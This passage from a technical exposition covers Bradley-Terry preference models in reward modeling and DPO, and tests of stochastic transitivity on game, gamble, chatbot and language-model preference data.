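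There are effectively only four items here, one for each combination of features, and each appears in many comparisons. The prediction still depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that log-odds add. If annotators stop caring about politeness when an answer is wrong, the prediction will be too low.

Springall used features in this way in 1973, with a weighted sum as the score. A neural network computes its own features and can combine them in more complicated ways. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, conference version) gives conditions under which this works.

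A model in which each annotator adds a personal bias to a response's true utility gives the Bradley-Terry formula only if, for every pair of responses, the difference between an annotator's biases toward the two responses follows the standard logistic distribution. This strong assumption rules out unusually divisive pairs and, because the distribution is centered on zero, biases that annotators share.

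Sun and colleagues then prove that the network's predicted probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. They represent each response by an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that a language model computes from the text, and assume that the true utility is a smooth function of the embedding. They also assume that near-certain preferences are rare and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound on the error shrinks like

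$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s + d}}$$

where $s$ measures smoothness and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how rare near-certain preferences are.

The bound is very weak when $d$ is large. With $s = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 100$, the exponent is $-1/26$, so halving the bound takes about 67 million ($2^{26}$) times as much data. Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. The theorem shows that the method works given enough data, but it can't explain why reward models are useful after tens of thousands of comparisons. Presumably what annotators care about depends on far fewer than $d$ features.

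A corollary bounds the error in the score differences. The bound includes the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is close to the win probability. This factor is 4 for an even pair and about 101 when one response wins 99% of the time, so the bound is looser for lopsided pairs. Thurstone made a similar point about lopsided proportions in 1927. Sun and colleagues conclude that the estimate converges to the true reward "up to an additive constant". If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant.

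### Which datasets fit the model

Pukdee and colleagues ask when a dataset of chosen and rejected responses can be represented by a Bradley-Terry model at all. Let $p_+(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $p_-(y \mid x)$ the distribution of rejected ones. Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are independent draws from these distributions. If we know that a pair consists of $y$ and $y'$ but not which was chosen, the odds that it was $y$ are the ratio $p_+/p_-$ for $y$ divided by the same ratio for $y'$. Odds in the Bradley-Terry model are a ratio of strengths, so $p_+/p_-$ is the response's strength and its logarithm is the score:

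$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

The model therefore holds whenever the draws are independent. Conversely, any Bradley-Terry win probabilities could have come from some dataset with independent draws, though not necessarily from the one being studied.

This distinction matters in ordinary annotation. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are good and half are bad, annotators see two at random, and a good response beats a bad one 90% of the time. If responses of the same kind are interchangeable, the Bradley-Terry model holds with odds of 9:1. Good responses make up 70% of the chosen ones and 30% of the rejected ones. The log-ratio formula wrongly gives odds of $(0.7/0.3)^2 \approx 5.4$, or a win probability of 84%, because the chosen and rejected responses aren't independent. Fitting the Bradley-Terry likelihood directly would recover the 90%.

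Developers can make the chosen and rejected responses independent by taking the chosen ones from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. The Bradley-Terry model is then exactly true, but the score measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which may have little to do with quality. Suppose the strong model opens 60% of its responses with "Certainly" and the weak model 20%, independently of everything else in the response. Opening with "Certainly" then multiplies a response's odds of being the chosen one by $(0.6/0.2)/(0.4/0.8) = 6$, even if the word has no value to the reader.

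If someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. When it doesn't, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two ways for a reward model to be misspecified. The preferences may not depend on a difference between two scores, or they may depend on one but with a score function that the network cannot represent. Their method uses a second, more flexible preference model to reduce the noise in the reward model's estimates. On a standard dataset of helpful and harmless responses, judges preferred its outputs to those of existing methods 77–81% of the time. But in their theorem, the correction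 does not change the performance loss that comes from the wrong model, so the method reaches the same approximation with less noise.

### Margin and connectivity

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is true, some datasets are much easier to learn from than others. Pukdee and colleagues start from the fact that a learned score orders two responses correctly if the error in their score difference is smaller than the true difference, which they call the margin. The larger the margin, the larger the error can be without changing the order.

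The size of the error depends on what they call connectivity. Take two candidate score functions $f$ and $g$, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the differences that they assign to a pair. The connectivity is the smallest possible value, over all choices of $f$ and $g$, of

$$\frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over test responses to the same prompt}}$$

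Connectivity is low if two score functions can nearly agree on the training pairs but differ a lot on the test responses. Suppose the two responses in every training pair have the same length. Adding a length bonus to the score changes no training prediction but can change the order of test responses. If the network can represent such a bonus, the connectivity is zero. When each item has its own free score, connectivity reduces to a standard measure of how well the comparisons link the items.

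To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear function of the same fixed embeddings. The test responses came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following examples, and another reward model labeled them.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
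| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but did better than the two datasets with low connectivity, both focused on safety. UltraFeedback did best, with a large margin and fairly high connectivity. These results are consistent with the theory, but four datasets are not much evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. In the synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

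The advice to seek large margins differs from Sun and colleagues' recommendation to compare responses with similar rewards because the two have different aims. If one response is far better than the other, it is easy to learn which is better but hard to learn by how much.

### What order consistency guarantees

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only get the order right. They call a learned score $\hat r$ order-consistent if, for any two responses with different true rewards,

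$$\big(\hat r(x_1, y_1) - \hat r(x_2, y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)\big) > 0$$

Nobody observes the true reward $r$, so the condition cannot be checked directly. Agreement with the annotators' labels is used instead, on the assumption that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more often when the difference in reward is larger.

Suppose that $\hat r$ agrees with the labels with probability at least $1 - \delta\varepsilon$, where $\delta < 1$ and $\varepsilon < 3/20$. Suppose also that, on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs, annotators are right with probability at least $\sqrt{1 - 3\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2} + \varepsilon$. Sun and colleagues' result is that $\hat r$ then gives the true order with probability at least

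$$1 - 4\varepsilon - \delta - \kappa$$

The conditions on $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ require more than 85% agreement with the labels. But even if $\kappa = 0$, the bound is positive only if $4\varepsilon + \delta < 1$, which forces $\delta\varepsilon$ below 1/16 and the agreement above 93.75%. The agreement must exceed 98.4% to guarantee that the learned order does better than a coin flip.

Results on real data fall far short of this. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that 23 reward models and AI judges agreed with the human labels 57% to 68% of the time on the human-preference part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. Annotator error may explain much of the disagreement, since even a perfect reward model agrees with the labels only as often as the labels are right. Sun and colleagues themselves treat annotator error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic,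 and a perfect reward model would fail the entry requirement at any rate above 15%.

A simpler bound is also stronger. The learned order of a pair can be wrong only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. If $\hat r$ agrees with a share $a$ of the labels, and a share $q$ of the labels are right, then $\hat r$ is right on at least $a + q - 1$ of the pairs. With $a = q = 0.9$, this guarantees 80%. With $a = 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$, it guarantees only 43%, which is still too low to be useful.

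We can say more if label errors are pure noise. Suppose every label is right with probability $q$, independently of whether the reward model is right. If the reward model is right on a share $c$ of pairs, its agreement with new labels is $a = cq + (1-c)(1-q)$, so

$$c = \frac{a + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

With the same numbers, $c = 0.86$, so a reward model that agrees with only 68% of labels could be right about 86% of pairs. This estimate would be too high if annotators tended to make the same mistakes, because the reward model would learn them too.

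### Training a classifier instead

If only the order matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose ignoring which responses were compared with each other. They train an ordinary classifier to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones and use its log-odds as the score.

The classifier estimates the chance that a response wins against a random opponent, so ranking responses by its output is a version of ranking by average win probability that uses features instead of repeated comparisons. Sun and colleagues prove that under the Bradley-Terry model the classifier's ideal log-odds are at least the true reward minus a constant. The earlier argument for $\tau$ shows that these log-odds put responses in the right order if the responses face a common mix of opponents, which the bound alone does not imply. Responses to the same prompt face a common mix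 if one model generated them all and they were paired at random.

The classifier's scores mean different things for different prompts. If the model usually gets a question wrong, a mediocre answer to it will win most of its comparisons and receive a high score. This is not a problem when choosing among answers to the same question.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models, two prompt datasets, and five random seeds for each setting, and they varied the amount and quality of annotation. For the main test, each language model generated 500 responses to a prompt, and the reward model picked one. An existing "golden" reward model served as the true reward and also supplied the annotations, with added noise.

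The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry models, and their advantage persisted as the number of annotations rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Their performance also fell less as the labels became noisier. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This makes sense because the classifiers ignore which response each one was compared with, and that explains much of the result when the labels are clean. Ignoring it loses less information when the labels are noisy.

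The Bradley-Terry model was exactly true in these simulations, because the annotators preferred response 1 with probability $\sigma(b(r_1 - r_2))$, where $b$ controlled the noise and the scores were $b\,r$. The classifiers' advantage is therefore not evidence against the model and must come from learning better from limited data or from easier training. It may not carry over to human annotators, whose mistakes are less random.

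In the same runs, comparisons between responses to *different* prompts produced better reward models than the usual comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes. In one of Sun and colleagues' theoretical examples, only 67.5% of such labels are right. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. The improvement was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar, and it mostly disappeared when they were diverse.

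Comparisons across prompts would also remove the arbitrary constant for each prompt. But the simulated annotators had a single numerical scale for all prompts, and it is much less clear that a person can say whether a good recipe is better than a slightly flawed proof, or that two people would mean the same thing by "better".

### When the right order is enough

In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model generates $N$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, because any increasing transformation of them leaves the same response on top. Sun and colleagues' experiments use best-of-$N$ sampling, so their results support the claim that order is enough only where it is true by construction.

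In practice a reward model's order is only approximately right, and best-of-$N$ depends on which response it ranks first. Suppose a reward model orders 500 responses perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only 499 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 99.6%, but best-of-500 returns the worst response. Accuracy on random pairs can therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model will do at best-of-$N$.

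A chatbot's average reward depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. One chatbot always gives the middle response, and another gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40%. Their average rewards are 1 and 1.2, so the second chatbot is better. If the middle reward is 1.9 instead of 1, the order of the responses is the same, but the averages are 1.9 and 1.2, so the first chatbot is better.

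The same problem arises when developers use a reward model to train a language model. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, partly because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the trained model gives response $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model. Training maximizes, on average over prompts,

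$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now between distributions over responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. An arbitrary constant for each prompt still has no effect, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it. But the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. If the original model gives all three responses equally often and $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are:

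| Rewards | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 7% | 44% | 49% |

Sun and colleagues write that changing the reward by an increasing transformation "won't affect optimization results". This is true if training can always choose the single best response, but false if training penalizes drift from the starting model. For example, when the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, training with this penalty on one transformed set of rewards lowers the average true reward from 1.58 to 1.42.

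The Bradley-Terry assumption matters more for training a language model than for ranking responses. Suppose one response beats a reference response 75% of the time and another beats it 99% of the time. The logistic link puts the second response 4.2 times as far above the reference as the first, and Thurstone's link puts it 3.4 times as far. Both links give the same order, but training on the two sets of scores generally produces different language models, even if we adjust $\beta$. Strong stochastic transitivity does not determine which gaps are right, because it assumes only an order.

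Direct preference optimization, a widely used method that trains the language model without a separate reward model, depends on the gaps in the same way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the optimal $\pi$ to express the reward in terms of the language model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

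The last term would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with a different formula for the score. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model.

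The method also has the problem of the unbeaten item. If a response won its only comparison and shared features don't constrain the fit, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. The rejected response's probability then goes to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty on drift has no effect. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and co-authors on this kind of overfitting.

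### Judged quality and actual quality

All these guarantees concern what annotators prefer, which may differ from what is good. Suppose two responses have actual qualities of 1.0 and 0.8, but the second is longer, and its extra length makes it look 0.5 better. Annotators then compare 1.0 with 1.3, and the better response wins with probability $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$.

More comparisons make the wrong ranking more likely. The better response has a 43% chance of winning one comparison, but only about a 5% chance of winning most of a hundred. The Bradley-Terry model may still fit perfectly, with the log-odds around every triangle of responses summing to zero, and its scores will converge to quality as the annotators judge it. Checking the model against more labels from the same annotators would not reveal the error.

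Sun and colleagues exclude this case from their order guarantee by assuming that annotators are right at least half the time, however small the difference in quality. Their simulated annotators satisfied that assumption, so the 12,000 runs do not show what happens when it fails.

Confidence, like length, can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that annotators may reward it even when an answer is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records which response won but not why, so a reward model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many comparisons. Shared features therefore spread errors as well as making up for missing matches. If annotators overvalue length on some prompts, the reward model may favor long responses on prompts where no annotator made that mistake.

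One remedy is to estimate the effect of length and remove it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a length penalty during training, among other measures. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from the longer response's score restores the correct order. But longer responses may win partly because they contain more of what the annotator wanted. If 0.3 of the 0.5 reflects useful detail, the longer response is better, by 1.1 to 1.0, and removing the whole effect would reverse a correct order. The shorter response's win probability is 43% in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as checking whether the longer response's additional claims are true.

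## Whether real preference data fit the models

Observed win fractions almost never satisfy the Bradley-Terry triangle condition exactly, and they often violate SST by chance. Showing that the true win probabilities $M$ violate either condition therefore requires results that would be very unlikely if $M$ satisfied it. Small experiments that repeat each comparison many times can provide such results, but large datasets often can't, because they compare most pairs rarely or never.

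### Cycles that arise by chance

If three items are evenly matched and each pair meets once, the results form a cycle 25% of the time. If the items have an order and the better one always has a 60% chance of winning, they form a cycle 24% of the time. Even in a true Condorcet cycle, where each item beats the next with probability 2/3, the results form a cycle only 33% of the time.

No test of transitivity can work with one comparison per pair and no further assumptions. Suppose first that all items are evenly matched, so the Bradley-Terry model holds with equal scores. Suppose instead that a coin toss for each pair decided in advance which item always beats the other, so about a quarter of all triples are cycles. If each pair meets once, every result is a fair coin toss in both cases, and the data have the same distribution. A test that wrongly rejects transitivity 5% of the time in the first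 case will therefore detect the cycles in the second only 5% of the time.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* proves a similar limit for comparing two populations. If each population supplies one comparison per pair and $M$ is unrestricted, no test can reliably detect a root mean square difference of 50 percentage points between the two populations' win probabilities.

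Many datasets are even sparser. Tang and colleagues used chess data with 11.6 million games, but the 184,920 players form 17 billion pairs, so at least 99.9% of the pairs never played each other. Researchers can repeat a few comparisons many times, as psychologists do, or test a model that links the pairs, such as Bradley-Terry.

### Choices between gambles

In 1969 Amos Tversky published the best-known attempt to find cycles in one person's choices. He used five gambles whose chance of winning rose in steps of 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell in steps of 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00. A shaded sector on a wheel showed the chance of winning, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to win, and people might choose between them by the prize. The first and last gambles had obviously different chances, so the same people might choose the one more likely to win, which would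 complete a cycle. Tversky selected eight subjects who had seemed prone to this pattern in a preliminary session, and each chose between every pair 20 times.

Tversky concluded that some subjects violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST) by more than sampling error could explain. Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed the data in 1985 with a test designed for order constraints and found a significant violation in only one of the eight subjects. *Risky decision making* raises a different objection, that a person who switches between several transitive preferences can appear to have cyclic ones when their choices are combined. It also reports that later experiments failed to replicate Tversky's pattern.

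In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is still lacking. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) pools Tversky's eight subjects with 18 from a later experiment and ranks them on a scale of rationality rather than passing or failing each one. For pairwise choices, the scale depends only on stochastic transitivity. Nine of the 26 subjects were maximally rational on this scale.

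The evidence on SST is more mixed. In *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (1997), Ballinger and Wilcox rejected all the parametric forms they tested but usually did not reject SST. However, *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and co-authors that found much evidence against SST and little against WST.

These findings are compatible if the results depend on which items are compared. Many known violations come from experiments designed so that some pairs would be easier to compare than others, such as lotteries with decoys. A set of items chosen for other reasons may rarely have crossing rows. Passing a test is also weak evidence when each comparison is repeated only a few times.

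Preferences between ordinary items can violate SST too. Si describes an experiment on snacks in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. SST would require the last figure to be at least 84%. If we treat these fractions as the true probabilities, the majority order is KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks. The average win probabilities are 0.65 for KitKat, 0.41 for M&M's and 0.44 for Fruit Snacks, so ranking by wins puts Fruit Snacks above M&M's. The fractions pool many people, and Si shows that differences in taste between people could produce this pattern.

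### Testing Bradley-Terry on eight datasets

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on seven datasets of games and one of chatbot comparisons, which had 129 language models and about 1.5 million votes. They report that the test rejects the model on all eight, with $p = 0.001$ for the chatbots and $p < 0.0001$ for the rest. These results are good evidence against the model for the chatbots and the card game Hearthstone, but the main test is doubtful for the other six datasets.

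The test splits a dataset at random into two halves and fits scores $\hat w_i$ to one of them. On the other half, it compares the ordinary model with a larger one:

$$\sigma(w_i - w_j) \quad \text{against} \quad \sigma(w_i - w_j + \alpha_1 \hat w_i + \alpha_2 \hat w_j)$$

Each model also fits its own scores $w$ to this half. If Bradley-Terry is true, the added terms can improve the fit only by chance.

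The problem is that the two terms should improve the fit only slightly even if the model is false, whatever the matrix $M$, including one with a Condorcet cycle. Any combination of the terms is a multiple of the difference $\hat w_i - \hat w_j$ plus a multiple of the sum $\hat w_i + \hat w_j$. The difference adds nothing, because the fitted scores $w$ can already account for it. The sum stays the same when the players swap places, so it can help only if being listed first is an advantage, and Tang and colleagues removed any such advantage by listing the players in random order.

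The test statistic was too small to reject the model for the chatbots, for Hearthstone, and for two other games, AlphaStar and Blotto, whose known win probabilities don't follow Bradley-Terry. On the sparse datasets it was often very large. For Go it was 193,411, although chance alone would rarely take it above 10. The large values probably arose because the fitting stopped too early. The best score for a player who won every game is infinite, so the optimizer never reaches it, and the added terms may let the optimizer get closer.

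For the chatbots and Hearthstone, Tang and colleagues replaced the added terms with $u_i v_j$ and $u_j v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are two further numbers for each item. They estimated these numbers from one half of the data and used the new terms in the model for the other half. The difference $u_i v_j - u_j v_i$ changes sign when the items swap places, as log-odds do, and it can represent cycles. This version can detect real violations, and it gave $p = 0.001$ for the chatbots. Since they tried it after the original version had failed to reject, a cautious reader might double the p-value to 0.002, which makes little difference.

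Another check used each player's Elo rating just before the game as the added terms. It rejected the model on all eight datasets when the ratings moved quickly. When they moved slowly, it did not reject the model for StarCraft ($p = 0.12$) or for the board game Renju ($p = 0.23$). Current ratings can predict results better than fixed scores simply because players improve or decline, so this check is evidence against fixed scores, but the Bradley-Terry formula could still be right at each moment.

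None of these tests rejects strong stochastic transitivity. The chatbot votes come from many people, and differences in how carefully they vote are enough to make the pooled votes deviate from the Bradley-Terry model, even if everyone agrees about the order.

### Why a false model can predict well

Tang and colleagues also used several methods to predict each game from the games before it. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill rank players by a single score, and the last two also track how uncertain it is. Elo2k gives each player eight numbers and can represent cycles. The simplest method uses only the two players' past win rate against each other, adjusted toward 50%.

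The table shows the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the method assigned to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693.

| Dataset | Games per player | Best of Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill | Elo2k | Record of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
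| Go | 60 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbots | 23,157 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

An Elo-type rating predicted best on every dataset except Hearthstone, whose "players" are 27 types of card deck. Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing the loss into two parts. The first is the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight, which is lower for a more flexible model. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from learning the parameters along the way. Unlike Elo2k, Elo has a guaranteed bound on its regret. With suitable step sizes, its average regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$ for $N$ players and $T$ games, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true.

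A rough calculation shows how much data a flexible method needs. Suppose one player beats another 60% of the time and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives 55%. That error raises the expected log loss by about 0.005 per game. Estimating the probability from $m$ games between the two players instead adds about $1/(2m)$ per prediction. Their record therefore predicts better than the Bradley-Terry fit only after about 100 games, and most pairs of chess players have never played each other.

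The simulations support this explanation. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from several matrices that satisfied SST or WST but not Bradley-Terry. With 1,000 players, or 200 games each, Elo did well and the flexible methods had high regret. With 100 players, or 2,000 games each, the flexible methods could outperform Elo where they fitted $M$ better. When players' strengths also changed and players met opponents of similar rank, Elo2k did much worse, while Elo still did reasonably well. Methods that predicted better also tended to order more pairs correctly, although uneven matchmaking can still make Elo rank players wrongly.

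Sparse data can't be the whole explanation, because the chess and Go data are both sparse, yet plain Elo did slightly worse than Elo2k on chess and clearly worse on Go. TrueSkill beat Elo2k on both, perhaps because it changes a new player's score faster than an established player's. Glicko does the same, and it beat Elo2k on chess and was almost level with it on Go.

The chatbot data are dense enough to fit a more flexible model than Bradley-Terry, but even in hindsight the best Elo2k fit was barely better than the best Bradley-Terry fit. With about 1.5 million votes, a test can detect a departure from Bradley-Terry that is too small to matter for most predictions.

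### Seven language models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied choices made by language models instead of people. They gave four tasks, each with 50 items, to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in every task, with four wordings of the prompt, both orders of presentation and several samples of each. Random letters labeled the options.

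To measure violations, Chawla and colleagues list the items by average win probability and take every triple $i, j, k$ in that order. The SST deficit is the average over all triples of

$$\max\big(\max(\hat M_{ij}, \hat M_{jk}) - \hat M_{ik},\ 0\big)$$

where $\hat M$ contains the observed win fractions. The female frogs' choices among three males have a deficit of $0.84 - 0.69 = 0.15$. The deficit can't be negative, so sampling noise produces a positive value even when $M$ satisfies SST, and the researchers need a baseline.

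In the baseline model, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is a nondecreasing function of the gap between the two items' average win probabilities. The test fits this function to the data, simulates 1,000 datasets from it with the same number of comparisons, and counts how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the real one.

Chawla and colleagues report that the test rejects the baseline in "nearly all cases" on the pooled data, which combine all the prompts and both orders. They also report that it does so for every model and task in a control that repeats the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. For this control, the text gives $p < 0.01$ throughout, while the caption of the results table gives $p \le 0.05$, with most tests at 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 simulations.

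The size of the effect varied widely. In the control, the typical excess over the baseline was 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas, 0.012 for GPT-OSS on the jokes, and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

"Nearly all" is the safer conclusion, because the control doesn't remove the effect of presentation order. Chawla and colleagues numbered the items, and in each control condition the lower-numbered item came either always first or always second. If a model tends to pick the first option, the win probabilities include that bias.

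Suppose that items 1, 2 and 3 have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, that the lower-numbered item always comes first, and that coming first adds 1 to an item's log-odds of winning. Then item 1 beats item 2 with probability $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$, and item 2 beats item 3 with the same probability, but item 1 beats item 3 with probability only $\sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.45$. The bias has created a cycle, even though the scores give the items a clear order. Averaging over both orders of presentation removes the cycle, because the average probability is again an increasing function of the score difference. The pooled data are therefore the better control for order effects, though averaging the two orders separately for each prompt would be better still.

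The baseline is also narrower than SST because it requires a link function, while the matrix for the four cars satisfies SST without one. For such a matrix, the simulations might underestimate the deficit that noise alone produces. This could matter for an excess of 0.0002, but it is much less likely to explain an excess of 0.092.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, but a violation of SST alone doesn't imply this. The child with the bicycles and the pony can have one fixed order of preference and still violate SST, because some comparisons are harder than others. Chawla and colleagues also give an example of a majority cycle, which is stronger evidence. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, so some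 cycles are likely to occur by chance if many of the choices are close.

### Looking for evidence of an order

A test may fail to reject transitivity because the sample is too small, so failing to reject it isn't evidence that it holds. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting the null is evidence that it holds.

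For each triple of items, the test uses twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to measure how much better the observed win fractions explain the results than the best-fitting probabilities that violate WST or lie on the border of doing so. The test rejects the hypothesis that WST is violated at the 5% level if the smallest value over all triples exceeds 4.23. This threshold is the same for any number of items, provided that each pair is compared often enough.

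The thirty comparisons of A, B and C, in which A beat B 7–3, B beat C 6–4 and A beat C 9–1, do not pass, with a value of 2.05. They are still fairly compatible with A and C each having an even chance against B and A beating C 90% of the time, and a tiny change in the two even chances would be enough to create a cycle. The same win fractions would pass with about 21 comparisons per pair. With 20 comparisons per pair, as in Tversky's experiment, a subject who followed one order at least 15 times out of 20 on every pair would pass.

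Toyoda applied the test only to simulated data. In a hard case with two exact ties, the test falsely indicated WST about 5% of the time, which was the intended error rate. An earlier method that assumes there are no close pairs had a much higher error rate, which rose with more data. Toyoda's test requires every pair to be compared equally often, so it can't be used on most records of games, but it would suit a designed experiment like the one on language models. A corresponding test for SST is left for future work.

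### Which violations change the ranking

With enough balanced data, the consequences depend on which condition fails:

| What fails in $M$ | Example | Order by wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the triangle condition | Annotators who differ in carefulness | Matches the underlying order |
| SST, but averages follow the majorities | Frogs | Matches the majority order |
| SST, and averages contradict a majority | Snacks | Differs from the majority order |
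| WST | Condorcet's cycle | No majority order to match |

The Bradley-Terry probabilities are wrong in all four cases, but in the first two, someone who needs only a ranking can ignore the error. If the design is uneven, though, even the first kind of violation can reverse the fitted order, as it did with the chain of four items.

The size of an SST violation is a poor guide to its effect on the ranking. The three snacks violate SST, and ranking them by wins contradicts a majority, yet their SST deficit is zero. The deficit is calculated with the items ordered by average win probability, which puts Fruit Snacks above M&M's, and the inequality holds in that order. The frogs have a deficit of 0.15, but their ranking is unaffected.

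A more direct check is to look for pairs in which the lower-ranked item wins most of the direct comparisons. Close results should not count, because chance will reverse many of them. The chatbot dataset has on average 181 votes per pair. With that many votes, a lower-ranked model would have to win about 57% of them for a single reversal to be statistically significant, and more if one searches all 8,256 pairs. Nearly all pairs of players in the chess data have no games against each other, so this check cannot be used on them.

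## Preferences that have no single order

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator ranks the responses consistently. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Only the second group prefers B to A, so $M_{AB} = 2/3$, and likewise $M_{BC} = M_{CA} = 2/3$. These majorities form Condorcet's cycle. Pooling preserves SST when annotators share an order, but these three groups have different orders.

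Every response has the same average win probability:

$$\tau_A = \tau_B = \tau_C = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac12 + \frac23 + \frac13\right) = \frac12$$

When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their number of wins, so it gives a three-way tie and predicts 50% for every pair. The fit would be the same if everyone were indifferent among the responses, though nobody is.

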